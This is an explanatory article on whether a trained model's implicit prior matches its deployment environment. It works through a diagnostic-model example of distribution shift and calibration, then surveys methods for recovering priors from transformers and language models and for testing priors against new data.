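# Can a trained model's implicit priors be verified against the environment it will be deployed in?

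## What an implicit prior is and what it would mean for it to match

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. The examples determine the probability the model assigns to each outcome and how much each piece of evidence changes that probability. These assumptions make up the model's implicit prior, the probabilities it uses before it has any evidence about the case at hand. Nobody wrote these assumptions down, and they help only where the deployment environment resembles the examples. The deployment environment is the process that generates the inputs a model receives in use and the true outcomes that go with them. Whether anyone can verify that the prior matches this environment depends partly on statistics and partly on what "matches" means.

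Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its own patients, 10% of whom have a certain illness. The model relies on one sign, such as a shadow on a scan. The sign appears in 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and is absent in 90% of healthy patients (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 90 of those show the sign, as do 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Half of the 180 patients with the sign are ill, so the model learns to report a 50% chance of illness when the sign is present. Of the 820 patients without the sign, 10 are ill, so the chance for them is 1.2%.

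Now a screening clinic buys the model. The scanner is the same and the illness looks the same on it, but only 1% of the clinic's patients are ill. Of 1,000 patients, 10 are ill, and 9 of them show the sign. Another 99 of the 990 healthy patients also show it. The probability that a patient with the sign is ill is now 9 in 108, or 8.3%, but the model still outputs 50%.

Bayesian statistics has names for the parts of this calculation. The prior is the probability of illness before the scan, the likelihood is the probability of the sign given illness or given health, and the posterior is the probability of illness once the scan is in. Bayes' theorem connects them:

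P(ill | sign) = P(sign | ill) × P(ill) / P(sign)

In the hospital this comes to 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.5, and in the clinic to 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.108 = 0.083. The posterior predictive distribution gives the probabilities of the next observation. If a patient with the sign has a second scan, and its errors are independent of those of the first, the chance of seeing the sign again is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% in the hospital. In the clinic it is 16.7%, so a wrong prior also makes predictions about future evidence wrong. Only the 10% is a prior in the textbook sense, but the model also applies the two 90% figures to each new patient. Any of the three can be wrong in a new place, so the implicit prior includes them all.

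### How ordinary training builds the prior in

The 10% entered the model through the training objective, without anyone at the hospital typing it in. Suppose the hospital codes illness as 1 and health as 0, and trains the model to minimize the average squared error. For patients with the sign, 90 of whom are ill and 90 healthy, the single prediction that minimizes this error is the mean, 0.5. More generally, with enough data and a flexible enough model, a regressor (a model that predicts a number) fitted by squared error learns the training-set average of the target given the input.

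Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler (2022), in *Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics*, work this out for a measuring instrument. Write z for the true value and x for the instrument's reading. The trained network then computes

f(x) = ∫ z · p(x | z) · p_train(z) / p_train(x) dz

and p_train(z), the frequency of true values in the training set, stays in the formula however much data of the same sort one adds. In their simplest case the true values scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the instrument adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best answer to a reading x is then x/5. That is sound for the training population. For a population centred on 5, it turns an average reading of 5 into an estimate of 1.

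Their real case concerns jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons leave in a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The detector measures jet energies inaccurately, and physicists correct the measurements with a network trained on simulated collisions. Gambhir and colleagues trained one on ordinary jets to recover the combined mass of the two leading jets in a collision. The distribution of this mass falls steeply as mass increases. They then applied the network to jets imitating the decay of a new heavy particle with a mass of 2.8 TeV. Both samples used the same simulated events, weighted differently, so the detector was identical. The uncorrected measurements were about 5% too low in both. After correction, the average was nearly right for the ordinary jets but far off for the heavy particle.

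Physicists can avoid this problem. Gambhir and colleagues also trained a network to return the true value under which the reading is most probable, which leaves out p_train(z), and that network worked on both samples. This method still requires an unchanged detector and training data that cover the range of true values in use. It also doesn't give the hospital the *probability* of illness, which requires a base rate. It only identifies the condition that makes the sign most likely, which is illness in every clinic.

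The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no method can learn without a prior. Every learning algorithm does equally well on unseen cases when averaged uniformly over all possible problems, so an algorithm beats guessing only where its built-in assumptions suit the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a small example in which someone predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories, and any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. They think that people read too much into the uniform average, because if all histories are equally likely, the past carries no information about the future. They keep a weaker statement, that every purely data-driven algorithm fails on some problem that another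 such algorithm would solve.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the fit between prior and environment as alignment between an algorithm and the distribution of problems it meets. He adds that even choosing a model by its score on held-out data presupposes a prior, one that is hard to write down and that nobody disputes. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, found that the labels in real datasets compress far better than random ones, and that neural networks, some of them untrained, also favour simple patterns. This helps explain why learning works in so many fields, but it gives little reason to expect a model's prior to match the screening clinic, because "10% are ill" and "1% are ill" are about equally simple.

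### How environments differ

The move from hospital to clinic is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution a model's training or test data was drawn from and the distribution of the data it receives in use. The effect on the model depends on which part of the distribution changed.

In the clinic, the frequency of the labels changed. A label is the true outcome for an input, used to score a prediction. Under label shift, outcomes change in frequency while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends this assumption where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Researchers often cause label shift themselves. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points to studies that over-represent a rare illness to get a balanced sample. If the hospital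 had trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, its model would give a patient with the sign a 90% chance of illness, when the correct figure in the clinic is 8.3%. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can easily correct a model's prediction. The hospital's actual model gave odds of 1:1 from prior odds of 1:9, so the sign multiplies the odds by nine. The clinic's prior odds are 1:99, which gives 1:11, or 8.3%.

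In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the chance of each outcome given the input stays the same. Suppose family doctors near the hospital start to look at scans themselves and refer patients because of the shadow, so that 600 in 1,000 now arrive with it. As before, half of those patients are ill, so the model's 50% is still right. This is less reassuring when the inputs are richer, because a model that is only roughly right on some rare inputs does worse overall once they become more common, as *Shift Happens* (2021) warns.

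Under concept shift the chance of an outcome given the same input changes. Say a harmless infection starts to leave the same shadow, and 30% of healthy patients now show it. The hospital then has 90 ill and 270 healthy patients with the sign, and the right figure drops to 25%. (Taken literally, the definition covers label shift as well, since 50% became 8.3% there. The name is most useful for changes that no new base rate explains.)

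| Per 1,000 patients | Ill | With the sign | Ill, among those with the sign | Right figure | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 100 | 180 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| Label shift (screening clinic) | 10 | 108 | 9 | 8.3% | 50% |
| Covariate shift (referrals) | 305 | 600 | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| Concept shift (infection) | 100 | 360 | 90 | 25% | 50% |

Prevalence alone is a poor guide to whether the model is still right. It triples in the referral example, where the model stays right, and doesn't change in the infection example, where the model's figure is twice what it should be.

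### What would count as a match

On the strictest reading, the implicit prior matches if it equals the true frequencies: how common the illness is, and how common the sign is among the ill and among the healthy. If it does, and the model combines these figures correctly, every probability it reports is right for the evidence it has used.

On a weaker reading, the prior matches if the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. The hospital's model is not calibrated in the screening clinic, where it gives 108 of every 1,000 patients a 50% chance of being ill and only 9 of those 108 are. But even perfect calibration does not show that the prior matches. A model that ignores the scan and gives every patient a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of the clinic's patients are ill. It has the base rate right, but it acts as though the sign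 were equally common among the ill and the healthy, which is badly wrong.

Less extreme cases are harder to spot. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a cancer-risk model that gives a score of 60% to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. Yet everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, compared with 20% of the other half. The paper studies the error that remains, called the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to people with different true risks. According to *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), one can put a lower bound on this loss but hardly an upper one. A tester can therefore show that a model gives the same score to patients with different risks, but will struggle to rule this out.

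Many users would settle for good enough decisions, which depend on the costs of errors as well as on probabilities. Suppose a needless follow-up test costs the screening clinic 1 unit and a missed illness costs 19. Follow-up is then worthwhile whenever the chance of illness is above 5%. For patients with the sign, the model's estimate of 50% and the true 8.3% are both above that threshold; for patients without it, the model's 1.2% and the true 0.1% are both below. The model therefore makes the same decisions as a perfect model, even though its prior and calibration are wrong. If a missed illness costs only 4 units, the threshold rises to 20%, and the model still orders tests for patients with the sign when it should not. Per 1,000 patients, it orders 99 needless tests and misses one illness, which costs 103 units, while ordering no tests would cost 40.

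Calibration also does not guarantee good decisions. At the original costs, the model that tells everyone "1%" orders no tests and misses all ten illnesses, for a total of 190 units, compared with 118 for a model that uses the sign properly. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss from imperfect probabilities into a part that recalibration removes and a part that remains. Replacing "50%" with "8.3%" removes the 63 wasted units in the previous paragraph. Recalibration cannot remove the 72 units wasted here, because the model gives everyone the same answer and that answer is already calibrated.

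### Before, during and after use

A certificate, issued before a model is used, is a statement about the model's performance that is true with a stated probability under stated assumptions. The hospital could issue one for its own future patients by assuming they resemble its past ones. Its records are not enough to certify the model for the screening clinic, because they don't show how many of the clinic's patients are ill. Whoever certifies the model would need that figure from an outside source, such as a disease registry, and some reason to think that the sign behaves the same way at the clinic.

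During use, the clinic has scans within days but confirmed diagnoses perhaps months later. If label shift is the only change, it can estimate the prevalence from the scans, because the share of patients with the sign must equal 0.1 + 0.8 × the prevalence. A share of 10.8% then implies a prevalence of 1%. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running such models in healthcare, lists several methods that work from a model's predictions in this way. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) calls such estimation impossible without some assumption about how the distribution changes, since different environments can produce the same unlabelled data. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far off. In the hospital with the infection, the same calculation gives a prevalence of 32.5% when the true figure is 10%.

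Detecting failure after it happens requires the least theory, because the labels are available. If the model's 50% were right, the chance that at most one of ten patients with the sign turned out to be ill would be about 1%. In the screening clinic that chance is about 80%, so confirmed diagnoses for ten such patients will usually expose the error. By then, though, about 93 patients have passed through the clinic, and ten of them have been given a probability of illness six times too high.

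## Recovering the prior from a trained model

The screening clinic would find its error quickly if it could recover the 10% figure from the model it bought. The hospital's records contain that figure, but a buyer often gets only the model. Researchers have several methods for reconstructing a prior from a model's outputs alone. In these methods, they treat the model as if it combined its prior with evidence by Bayes' theorem. This description fits some small networks very well and large language models less well.

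### How training on many tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

For example, a model might be trained to predict flips of a coin whose sides are marked 1 and 0. For each training sequence, a program picks θ, the coin's probability of landing on 1, uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then simulates several hundred flips. The model never receives θ. Before each flip, it outputs a probability of a 1, and training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

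Now collect all the training sequences that begin with the same 32 flips, 5 of them ones and 27 of them zeros. If a 1 comes next in a share p of these sequences and the model outputs q, its average loss on that flip is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = p. The sequences come from coins with many values of θ, but mostly from coins that tend to produce about 5 ones in 32 flips. Bayes' theorem gives the exact proportions, so p is the average of θ under the posterior. In other words, it is the posterior predictive probability of a 1. With a uniform prior it comes to (5 + 1)/(32 + 2), or 17.6%. Training pushes the model towards this number without anyone programming Bayes' theorem into it.

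The argument applies to much more than coins. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) applies it to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The paper calls a transformer "Bayes-filtered" if each of its training sequences is generated by a task drawn from a prior. This class includes prior-fitted networks, which engineers train on synthetic datasets from a prior they choose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on log loss makes the transformer's predictions match the posterior predictive distribution of that prior. Real training doesn't fully meet these conditions. For example, hardly any two training sequences share their first 32 flips, so the network has to generalize from similar sequences and may end up with a different prior from the one that generated its data.

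### From predictions back to a prior

A model's first prediction reveals only the mean of its prior. The chance of a 1 on the first flip is 1/2 under both the uniform prior and a prior that puts all its weight on a fair coin. If the first flip lands on 1, the chance of another 1 rises to 2/3 under the uniform prior but stays at 1/2 under the fair-coin prior.

Bruno de Finetti's representation theorem generalizes this. It applies to exchangeable predictions, where the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability. For example, the uniform prior gives "1, 0" a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and gives "0, 1" the same. If order doesn't matter for sequences of any length, the theorem says the predictions match a process that draws a number θ once from some distribution, then repeatedly flips a coin that lands on 1 with probability θ. That distribution is the prior, and θ is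 the long-run share of ones. Anyone who can make the model generate long sequences can therefore recover its prior, even if nobody specified one.

Predictive Monte Carlo, a method that Fortini and Petrone published in 2020, does this using only the model's predictions:

1. Start from an empty prompt.
2. Draw the next observation from the model's predicted distribution, add it to the sequence, and continue for N steps. This is one rollout.
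3. Compute the task from the finished sequence. For a coin, this is the share of ones. The result is one draw from the implicit prior.
4. Repeat R times and plot the results.

To get a posterior, start from a prompt that contains data, and count those data in step 3.

Aswadi and colleagues tried this on a small transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior, using 1,000 rollouts of 450 flips each. From an empty prompt, the shares of ones closely followed the uniform distribution. They also used a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, for which the exact posterior is known. The uniform distribution is Beta(1,1), and data update a Beta(a,b) prior to Beta(a + ones, b + zeros). The posterior is therefore Beta(6,28), with a mean of 17.6% and a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Counting the prompt's flips, a rollout that adds 80 ones has a share of (5 + 80)/482 = 17.6%, and one that adds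 120 has a share of 25.9%. The histogram of all 1,000 rollouts closely followed Beta(6,28). Stopping at 450 flips adds some noise. For a coin with θ = 20%, the computed share is typically off by a little under 2 points.

### Why matching predictions can mislead

A more obvious approach is to pick a few candidate priors and check whose predictions the model's resemble. Earlier studies of these transformers did this, and Aswadi and colleagues show how it can fail. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of two inputs, with unknown weights, and the only observation is that inputs of 1 and 1 give an output of 1. A Gaussian prior gives a posterior centred on equal weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Under a "spike-and-slab" prior, which expects many weights to be close to zero, one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but either could be the larger, so the average weights are also 0.5 and 0.5. For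 new inputs of 1 and −1, both priors therefore predict an output of 0 on average. But the Gaussian prior's predictions form a single peak at 0, while the spike-and-slab prior's form two peaks, one on either side of 0. Comparing only the average predictions would miss this difference.

Comparing full probabilities is better, but may also miss large differences if the prompts are short. Suppose a factory makes only two types of coin, in equal numbers, with θ at 21.1% and 78.9%. A prior that describes this factory gives every sequence of up to three flips the same probability as the uniform prior. (The probabilities of sequences of n flips depend only on the prior's averages of θ, θ², ..., θⁿ, and the two priors agree on the first three.) After three ones in a row, the factory prior gives a 77.8% chance of another one, and the uniform prior gives 80%. After 20 ones in 32 flips, the figures are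 78.9% and 61.8%. A tester using short prompts would hardly notice that the factory prior rules out fair coins. Rollouts of several hundred flips would make this obvious, because the shares of ones under the factory prior would cluster around 21% and 79%.

### Three families of tasks

Aswadi and colleagues then moved to harder problems: urns with balls of 12 kinds in unknown proportions, linear regression with eight unknown weights, and Markov chains, in which the next of ten states depends on the current one. Order matters in a Markov chain, so de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply. But Diaconis and Freedman proved a similar theorem for sequences whose probability depends only on the first state and the number of transitions of each kind.

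For each family, they drew M tasks from a broad population and trained a model only on sequences from those tasks. They repeated this for many values of M, up to 65,536 for regression. The correct prior for this data puts all its weight on the M tasks, which amounts to memorizing them. A model might instead behave as if new tasks could come from anywhere in the population.

With short lists (eight tasks for urns and regression, four for Markov chains), the recovered prior matched the list, as did the recovered posterior for prompts that came from a task on the list. The fit was loosest for Markov chains, where a network of about 100,000 parameters must track 90 unknown probabilities. As the length of the list, M, grew, the posterior moved away from the list and towards the whole population, even though the list remained the correct prior for the training data. With 32 tasks (eight for Markov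 chains), the models at first behaved as if tasks came from the whole population, and switched to the list only with further training. Other researchers had already seen both effects in predictions. For urns, however, where prompts had 16 draws, the effect of M appeared in the recovered posteriors but not in the predictions.

Inspecting a model's training data is not enough to determine its prior, because two copies trained on the same data can have different priors if one trained for longer.

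For regression prompts from outside the list, predictive Monte Carlo recovered a posterior that matched neither the list nor the population. Either the model had some third way of responding to unfamiliar tasks, or its predictions there weren't close enough to exchangeable for the theorem to apply, in which case the rollouts don't represent a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues couldn't tell which, and they know of no practical test that would. They trust the method where its output agrees with a reference they can compute independently, which is reasonable but means that the method has the best support where the answer is already known.

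### Chains of questions for language models

It is unknown whether predictive Monte Carlo works on large language models. Their training text doesn't come from tasks drawn from a known prior, and there is no obvious θ to compute from a page of generated text. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, instead borrowed a method that psychologists had used to measure people's expectations about everyday quantities, such as how long men live.

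In the version for language models, the researchers tell GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a man's current age, such as 40, and ask how long he will live. If it answers 76, they draw a random age between 1 and 76, present it as a new man's age, and ask again. The answers form a chain, and if GPT-4 draws each one from its posterior, they eventually follow its prior, whatever the starting age.

The hospital's diagnostic model illustrates why this works. We start with an ill patient and simulate a scan, which shows the sign with a probability of 90%. The model then draws a diagnosis at random from its own probabilities (50% ill with the sign, 1.2% without), and we simulate a scan for a patient with that diagnosis and repeat. "Ill" follows "ill" 45.1% of the time and follows "healthy" 6.1% of the time. In a long chain, the share of "ill" settles at 10%, the hospital's prevalence, because at that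 share the moves into and out of "ill" balance.

The person running the chain supplies the scans, so they have to know how often the sign appears in healthy patients. In the same example, if they put this at 30% instead of 10%, the chain settles at 22.4%. The model must also draw its answers at random in proportion to their posterior probability. A model trained at the screening clinic that always chose the more probable condition would label everyone healthy, since even patients with the sign have only an 8.3% chance of being ill, and the chain would then give a prevalence of zero.

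Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 questions on each topic. For coins, GPT-4's answers clustered near 0% and 100% heads, as people's do. For lifespans, film takings, poem lengths and baking times, its most common answers were close to those of human participants. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate. Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4 with people by eye, because the human data were available only as published plots.

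Zhu and Griffiths tested whether a recovered prior could predict new judgments by GPT-4. GPT-4 estimated from small samples of DNA fragments how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. The researchers then predicted further estimates of this kind with Bayesian models that used different priors, including a uniform prior, which contains no information. For proteins that switch genes on, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger with the recovered prior (0.27 against 0.26). Zhu and Griffiths count this as a success, although the recovered prior outperformed the uniform prior only by a small margin and did worse in the error comparison for proteins that switch genes off.

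They also used the method on questions that language models tend to avoid. GPT-4's median year was 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a Mars colony. To get the first figure, the researchers gave GPT-4 a year in which human-level AI arrives, drawn uniformly between 2024 and its previous answer for superhuman AI. Nobody knows whether that is the right distribution, and a different one could have produced a different median.

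### Working backwards from answer probabilities

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, do without the chain. They use multiple-choice questions and record the probability that the language model gives to each option. They convert these into log-odds relative to one reference option, and assume that

observed log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence in the prompt + noise

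with the same prior for every prompt. Finding the prior from the observations is what mathematicians call an inverse problem. If the evidence in each prompt is known, the solution is simple: subtract it, average the results over all prompts, and shrink the average slightly towards zero.

Measuring the evidence in a prompt is hard, so Cheng and colleagues used prompts that contain none. In a shift cipher, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. Cheng and colleagues gave three small language models random strings of letters and asked for the shift. All 26 shifts are equally plausible for a random string, so any preference comes from the model. Google's two Gemma 3 models favoured small shifts, and the larger one strongly preferred a single shift. Julius Caesar's cipher used a shift of 3, and texts about ciphers often repeat this. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability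 more widely. Cheng and colleagues also tested the algorithm on artificial data with a known prior to confirm that it behaves as intended.

Their second experiment used BBQ, a set of questions for measuring social bias. They took only questions where the text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct, and sorted the answer options into stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unknown. The usual BBQ score is a single number, positive when a model leans towards stereotypes. The larger Gemma model had similar positive scores for religion and disability, but the recovered distributions were different. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown" and the rest leaned towards the stereotype, which is a mild bias. On disability, it rarely chose "unknown" and guessed in both directions, which is mostly overconfidence. A developer would want to treat these two problems differently.

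Cheng and colleagues' error bars measure uncertainty about an average, and they shrink with more prompts, whether or not the prompts share a single prior. If a model had one prior for questions about Islam and another for questions about Buddhism, the method would produce a precise estimate of the average of the two. Cheng and colleagues therefore seem too generous in reading their narrow error bars as a sign that the priors are well identified.

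### Testing whether the model is Bayesian

A Bayesian cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. After 5 ones in 32 flips, the chance of a 1 is 6/34. If a 1 comes next, this rises to 7/35, and if a 0 comes next, it falls to 6/35. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible new values average

6/34 × 7/35 + 28/34 × 6/35 = 6/34

which is exactly the current value. This is the martingale property, and one can test it on any model that generates its own data. Suppose a model moved to 25% after a 1 and to 17% after a 0. The average would be 18.4%, and the model's predictions would drift upwards on data that it made up itself. No prior can produce such a drift, so a model with one has no implicit prior in the strict sense.

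In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes applied a test of this kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral, and found that these models did not learn from examples in the prompt in a Bayesian way. Aswadi and colleagues, who review this work, report that TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables of data, fails the martingale test and also violates a weaker condition that would be enough for predictive Monte Carlo. Yet intervals computed from TabPFN's rollouts contained the truth about as often as they should, so rollouts can still be useful when a model fails the test. Attempts to check another weak condition on TabPFN have been inconclusive because they need too much computation.

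*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of tests on transformers that learn to choose actions. The tasks were bandits, in which each action has an unknown average reward and the model has to find the best action by trial and error. In theory, an ideally trained model will choose each action with the posterior probability that the action is best, a strategy known as Thompson sampling.

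In the simpler of these tasks, a Bayesian's choices depend only on how many times each action was tried and the total reward it earned. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted each record of past tries by reward, which leaves these numbers unchanged, and checked whether the model's choices changed. In a second test, they replaced the individual rewards with others that had the same average. The model's choices shifted in every setting. A version of the network that ignores order by design passed the sorting test but failed the second.

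With 5,000 records per test, even tiny departures from Bayesian behavior become statistically significant, so the study's p-values (many below 10⁻³⁰⁰) are a poor measure of how far from Bayesian the models are. Records sorted by reward are also very rare in training, and networks often behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs.

The martingale tests avoid this second problem, at least in part, because the model continues the record itself. Chen and colleagues built two variants that predict rewards as well as actions. One predicts the best action and its reward, and it failed every martingale test. But an action's rewards tend to be higher when it turns out to be the best than they are in general, so feeding these predictions back in as ordinary observations might make even a perfect Bayesian drift. The other variant predicts the next entry in a record of Thompson sampling, which should not cause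 drift, so its failure in all but two settings is more convincing. In one type of bandit, this variant also earned almost as much as real Thompson sampling, so good decisions don't show that a model has a coherent prior.

Some transformers come very close to the Bayesian ideal. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) trained small transformers to work out what kind of rule connects pairs of symbols. In one task, the rule either shifts all 16 symbols by the same number of places or scrambles them at random, with equal probability. The first pair doesn't distinguish between the two. If the second pair fits the same shift, the odds are 15 to 1 in favour of a shift, because a random scramble would fit only one time in 15. If a third pair also fits, the odds rise to 210 to 1. When the symbols were ordinary numbers, the uncertainty in the model's predictions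 differed from that of the exact Bayesian answer by an average of 0.12 bits, and a larger model reduced this gap to 0.005 bits.

The gap was 1.28 bits when the symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next, even though each sequence began with a key. A model with 112 times as many parameters reduced it only to 1.17 bits. When the symbols were arbitrary but their meanings stayed fixed, the gap fell to 0.009 bits. The same architecture can therefore be almost perfectly Bayesian on one task and far from Bayesian on a mathematically equivalent one. Large commercial language models were roughly Bayesian on these tasks, but their errors were about 55 times as large as those of the specially trained network. Dalal and colleagues treat that figure as a rough indication because they had only partial access to the commercial models' probabilities.

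### What a model states and what it acts on

One could also ask a language model for its prior. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) described a medical prediction task to a language model, such as diagnosing heart disease from a list of measurements, and asked for the likely weight of each measurement in a linear formula, with a margin of error. They repeated this with 100 wordings of the task to get a stated prior.

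To find the prior the model acts on, they had it make predictions for random made-up patients, as though it were applying a linear formula, and then worked out which weights would produce those predictions. The weights gave this prior when the prompt contained no real patients, and the posterior when it did.

The prior the model used for its predictions was less informative than the one it stated. Capstick and colleagues also calculated the posterior implied by the prior in use and the data, and found that the model approximated it inconsistently on real datasets. The stated prior still contained useful knowledge. A separate statistical model for detecting urinary tract infections in people with dementia reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study with this prior than with an uninformative one. An auditor who asks a language model for its assumptions may therefore get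 better ones than those behind its predictions.

### One set of outputs, many priors

The prior that Cheng and colleagues infer is a compact description of the language model's behaviour on certain prompts, given an assumption about the evidence those prompts contain. They stress that it is not an object stored in the model. The same is true of the priors inferred by the other methods. This matters in practice because different assumptions can lead to different priors that fit the same outputs perfectly.

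The model's outputs of 50% and 1.2% are consistent with the hospital's true figures, a prevalence of 10% and a sign that is right for 90% of both ill and healthy patients. They are also consistent with a prevalence of 20% and a sign that appears in 96% of ill patients and 24% of healthy ones. No number of diagnoses can distinguish these explanations. A model that also generated scans could, because the sign would appear in 18% of its simulated patients under the first explanation and 38.5% under the second. Predictive Monte Carlo has this advantage with the coin model, which generates all of its own data, but not with a diagnostic model, which is given its scans.

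The choice between the explanations affects patients once the model is used at the screening clinic. The clinic needs the hospital's prior odds to correct the model's answers for the clinic's prevalence. For a patient with the sign, the correct prior of 10% gives the right probability of illness, 8.3%, but a prior of 20% gives 3.9%. To know which prior is right, the clinic needs either the hospital's prevalence or the frequency of the sign among ill and healthy patients, and it cannot get either from the model's diagnoses.

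## Stating the prior openly and testing it against data

The screening clinic can test the hospital's prior if the hospital writes it down. Suppose the hospital's prior for the prevalence in other places is Beta(10,90), which has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and carries as much weight as data on 100 patients. The trained model's implicit prior is narrower, since it fixes the prevalence at exactly 10% everywhere. The clinic now has confirmed diagnoses for 100 patients, one of whom is ill.

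### Comparing the prior with outcomes

A prior and a model of how data arise together give a probability for every dataset one might see. This is the prior predictive distribution:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the prevalence and y the data. The statistician George Box proposed using this distribution to check models in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). If the actual data are among the least probable under the assumptions, the assumptions are in doubt. Box points out in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982) that Bayes' theorem can't provide this check, because the posterior is calculated assuming the model is true. He therefore uses Bayesian methods to estimate parameters and significance tests to criticize the model.

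For the clinic, one could run the check as a simulation: draw a prevalence from Beta(10,90), draw 100 patients at that prevalence, count the ill ones, and repeat. There is also a formula. With n patients and a Beta(α,β) prior, the probability of t ill patients is

m(t) = C(n,t) · B(t + α, n − t + β) / B(α,β)

where C(n,t) is the number of ways to choose t patients out of n and B is the beta function. This gives 0.07% for no ill patients and 0.39% for one, so the probability of one or fewer is 0.46%.

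That figure covers only surprises on the low side. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, add up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the observed result t₀:

P = M( m(t) ≤ m(t₀) )

where M stands for probability under the prior predictive distribution. Any count of 22 or more is also less probable than a count of one, which adds 0.97%. The two-sided value is therefore 1.4%, below the usual threshold of 5%. Evans and Moshonov call this prior-data conflict: some prevalences would explain the data well, but the prior gives them hardly any probability.

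The test has to use the right summary of the data. If the clinic applied Box's formula to the full list of 100 diagnoses in order, the conflict would disappear. Under this prior, any particular list with one ill patient is far more probable than any particular list with ten, because there are so many lists with ten. Only the all-healthy list is more probable than the clinic's, so the tail probability would be 99.9%. Evans and Moshonov require a minimal sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about θ and discards the rest. For the clinic, that is the number of ill patients, which is also what Box used in his own example of this type. *A limit result for the prior predictive* (Evans and Jang, 2011) shows another problem with using raw data. For measurements with normal noise, Box's tail probability approaches a uniform distribution as the data grow,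 whether or not the prior is any good.

A low tail probability could also mean that the model of the data is wrong. If ill patients tend to arrive in family groups, for example, their number varies more than the formula allows. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, therefore check the data model first and the prior only if the data model passes. Evans and Moshonov use the same order.

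A conflict doesn't always matter, because enough data will outweigh any prior that doesn't rule out the truth. After one ill patient in 100, the clinic's most probable prevalence is 5.1% under the hospital's prior and 1% under a uniform one. If the illness rate stays at 1%, the two estimates differ by less than half a percentage point after about 1,500 patients.

### Limits of the test

The test needs outcomes from the new environment. Once the clinic has 100 confirmed diagnoses, it could also estimate the prevalence directly, and a standard 95% interval would run from 0.03% to 5.4%, which already excludes 10%. The count also does not test the rest of the implicit prior, such as the assumption that the sign appears in 90% of ill patients. The clinic has only one ill patient so far, which is too few to check that assumption.

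The test also has little power against vague priors. A hospital could reasonably state any of the three priors below, and the first two have the same mean.

| Prior on prevalence | Tail probability for 1 ill in 100 | Results that count as conflict at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(10,90) | 1.4% | 2 or fewer ill, or 20 or more |
| Beta(1,9) | 92% | 30 or more ill |
| Uniform | 100% | none |

A hospital could avoid any conflict between its prior and the data by stating a very wide prior, which claims to know very little. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns against widening a prior for this purpose because it biases the analysis. A prior spread over a huge range makes almost any specific hypothesis look good by comparison.

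A prior can pass this test and still be a poor guide. Evans and Jang proved that, as data accumulate, the tail probability converges to the total prior probability of the values of θ whose prior density is no higher than the true value's. If the clinic's true prevalence were 5%, this limit would be about 9%, so the test would not detect a conflict even with a million patients, although the hospital's expectation would be twice the true figure. This is somewhat reasonable, because Beta(10,90) allows for places with a prevalence of 5%. But passing shows only that the true value isn't far out in the tails of the prior.

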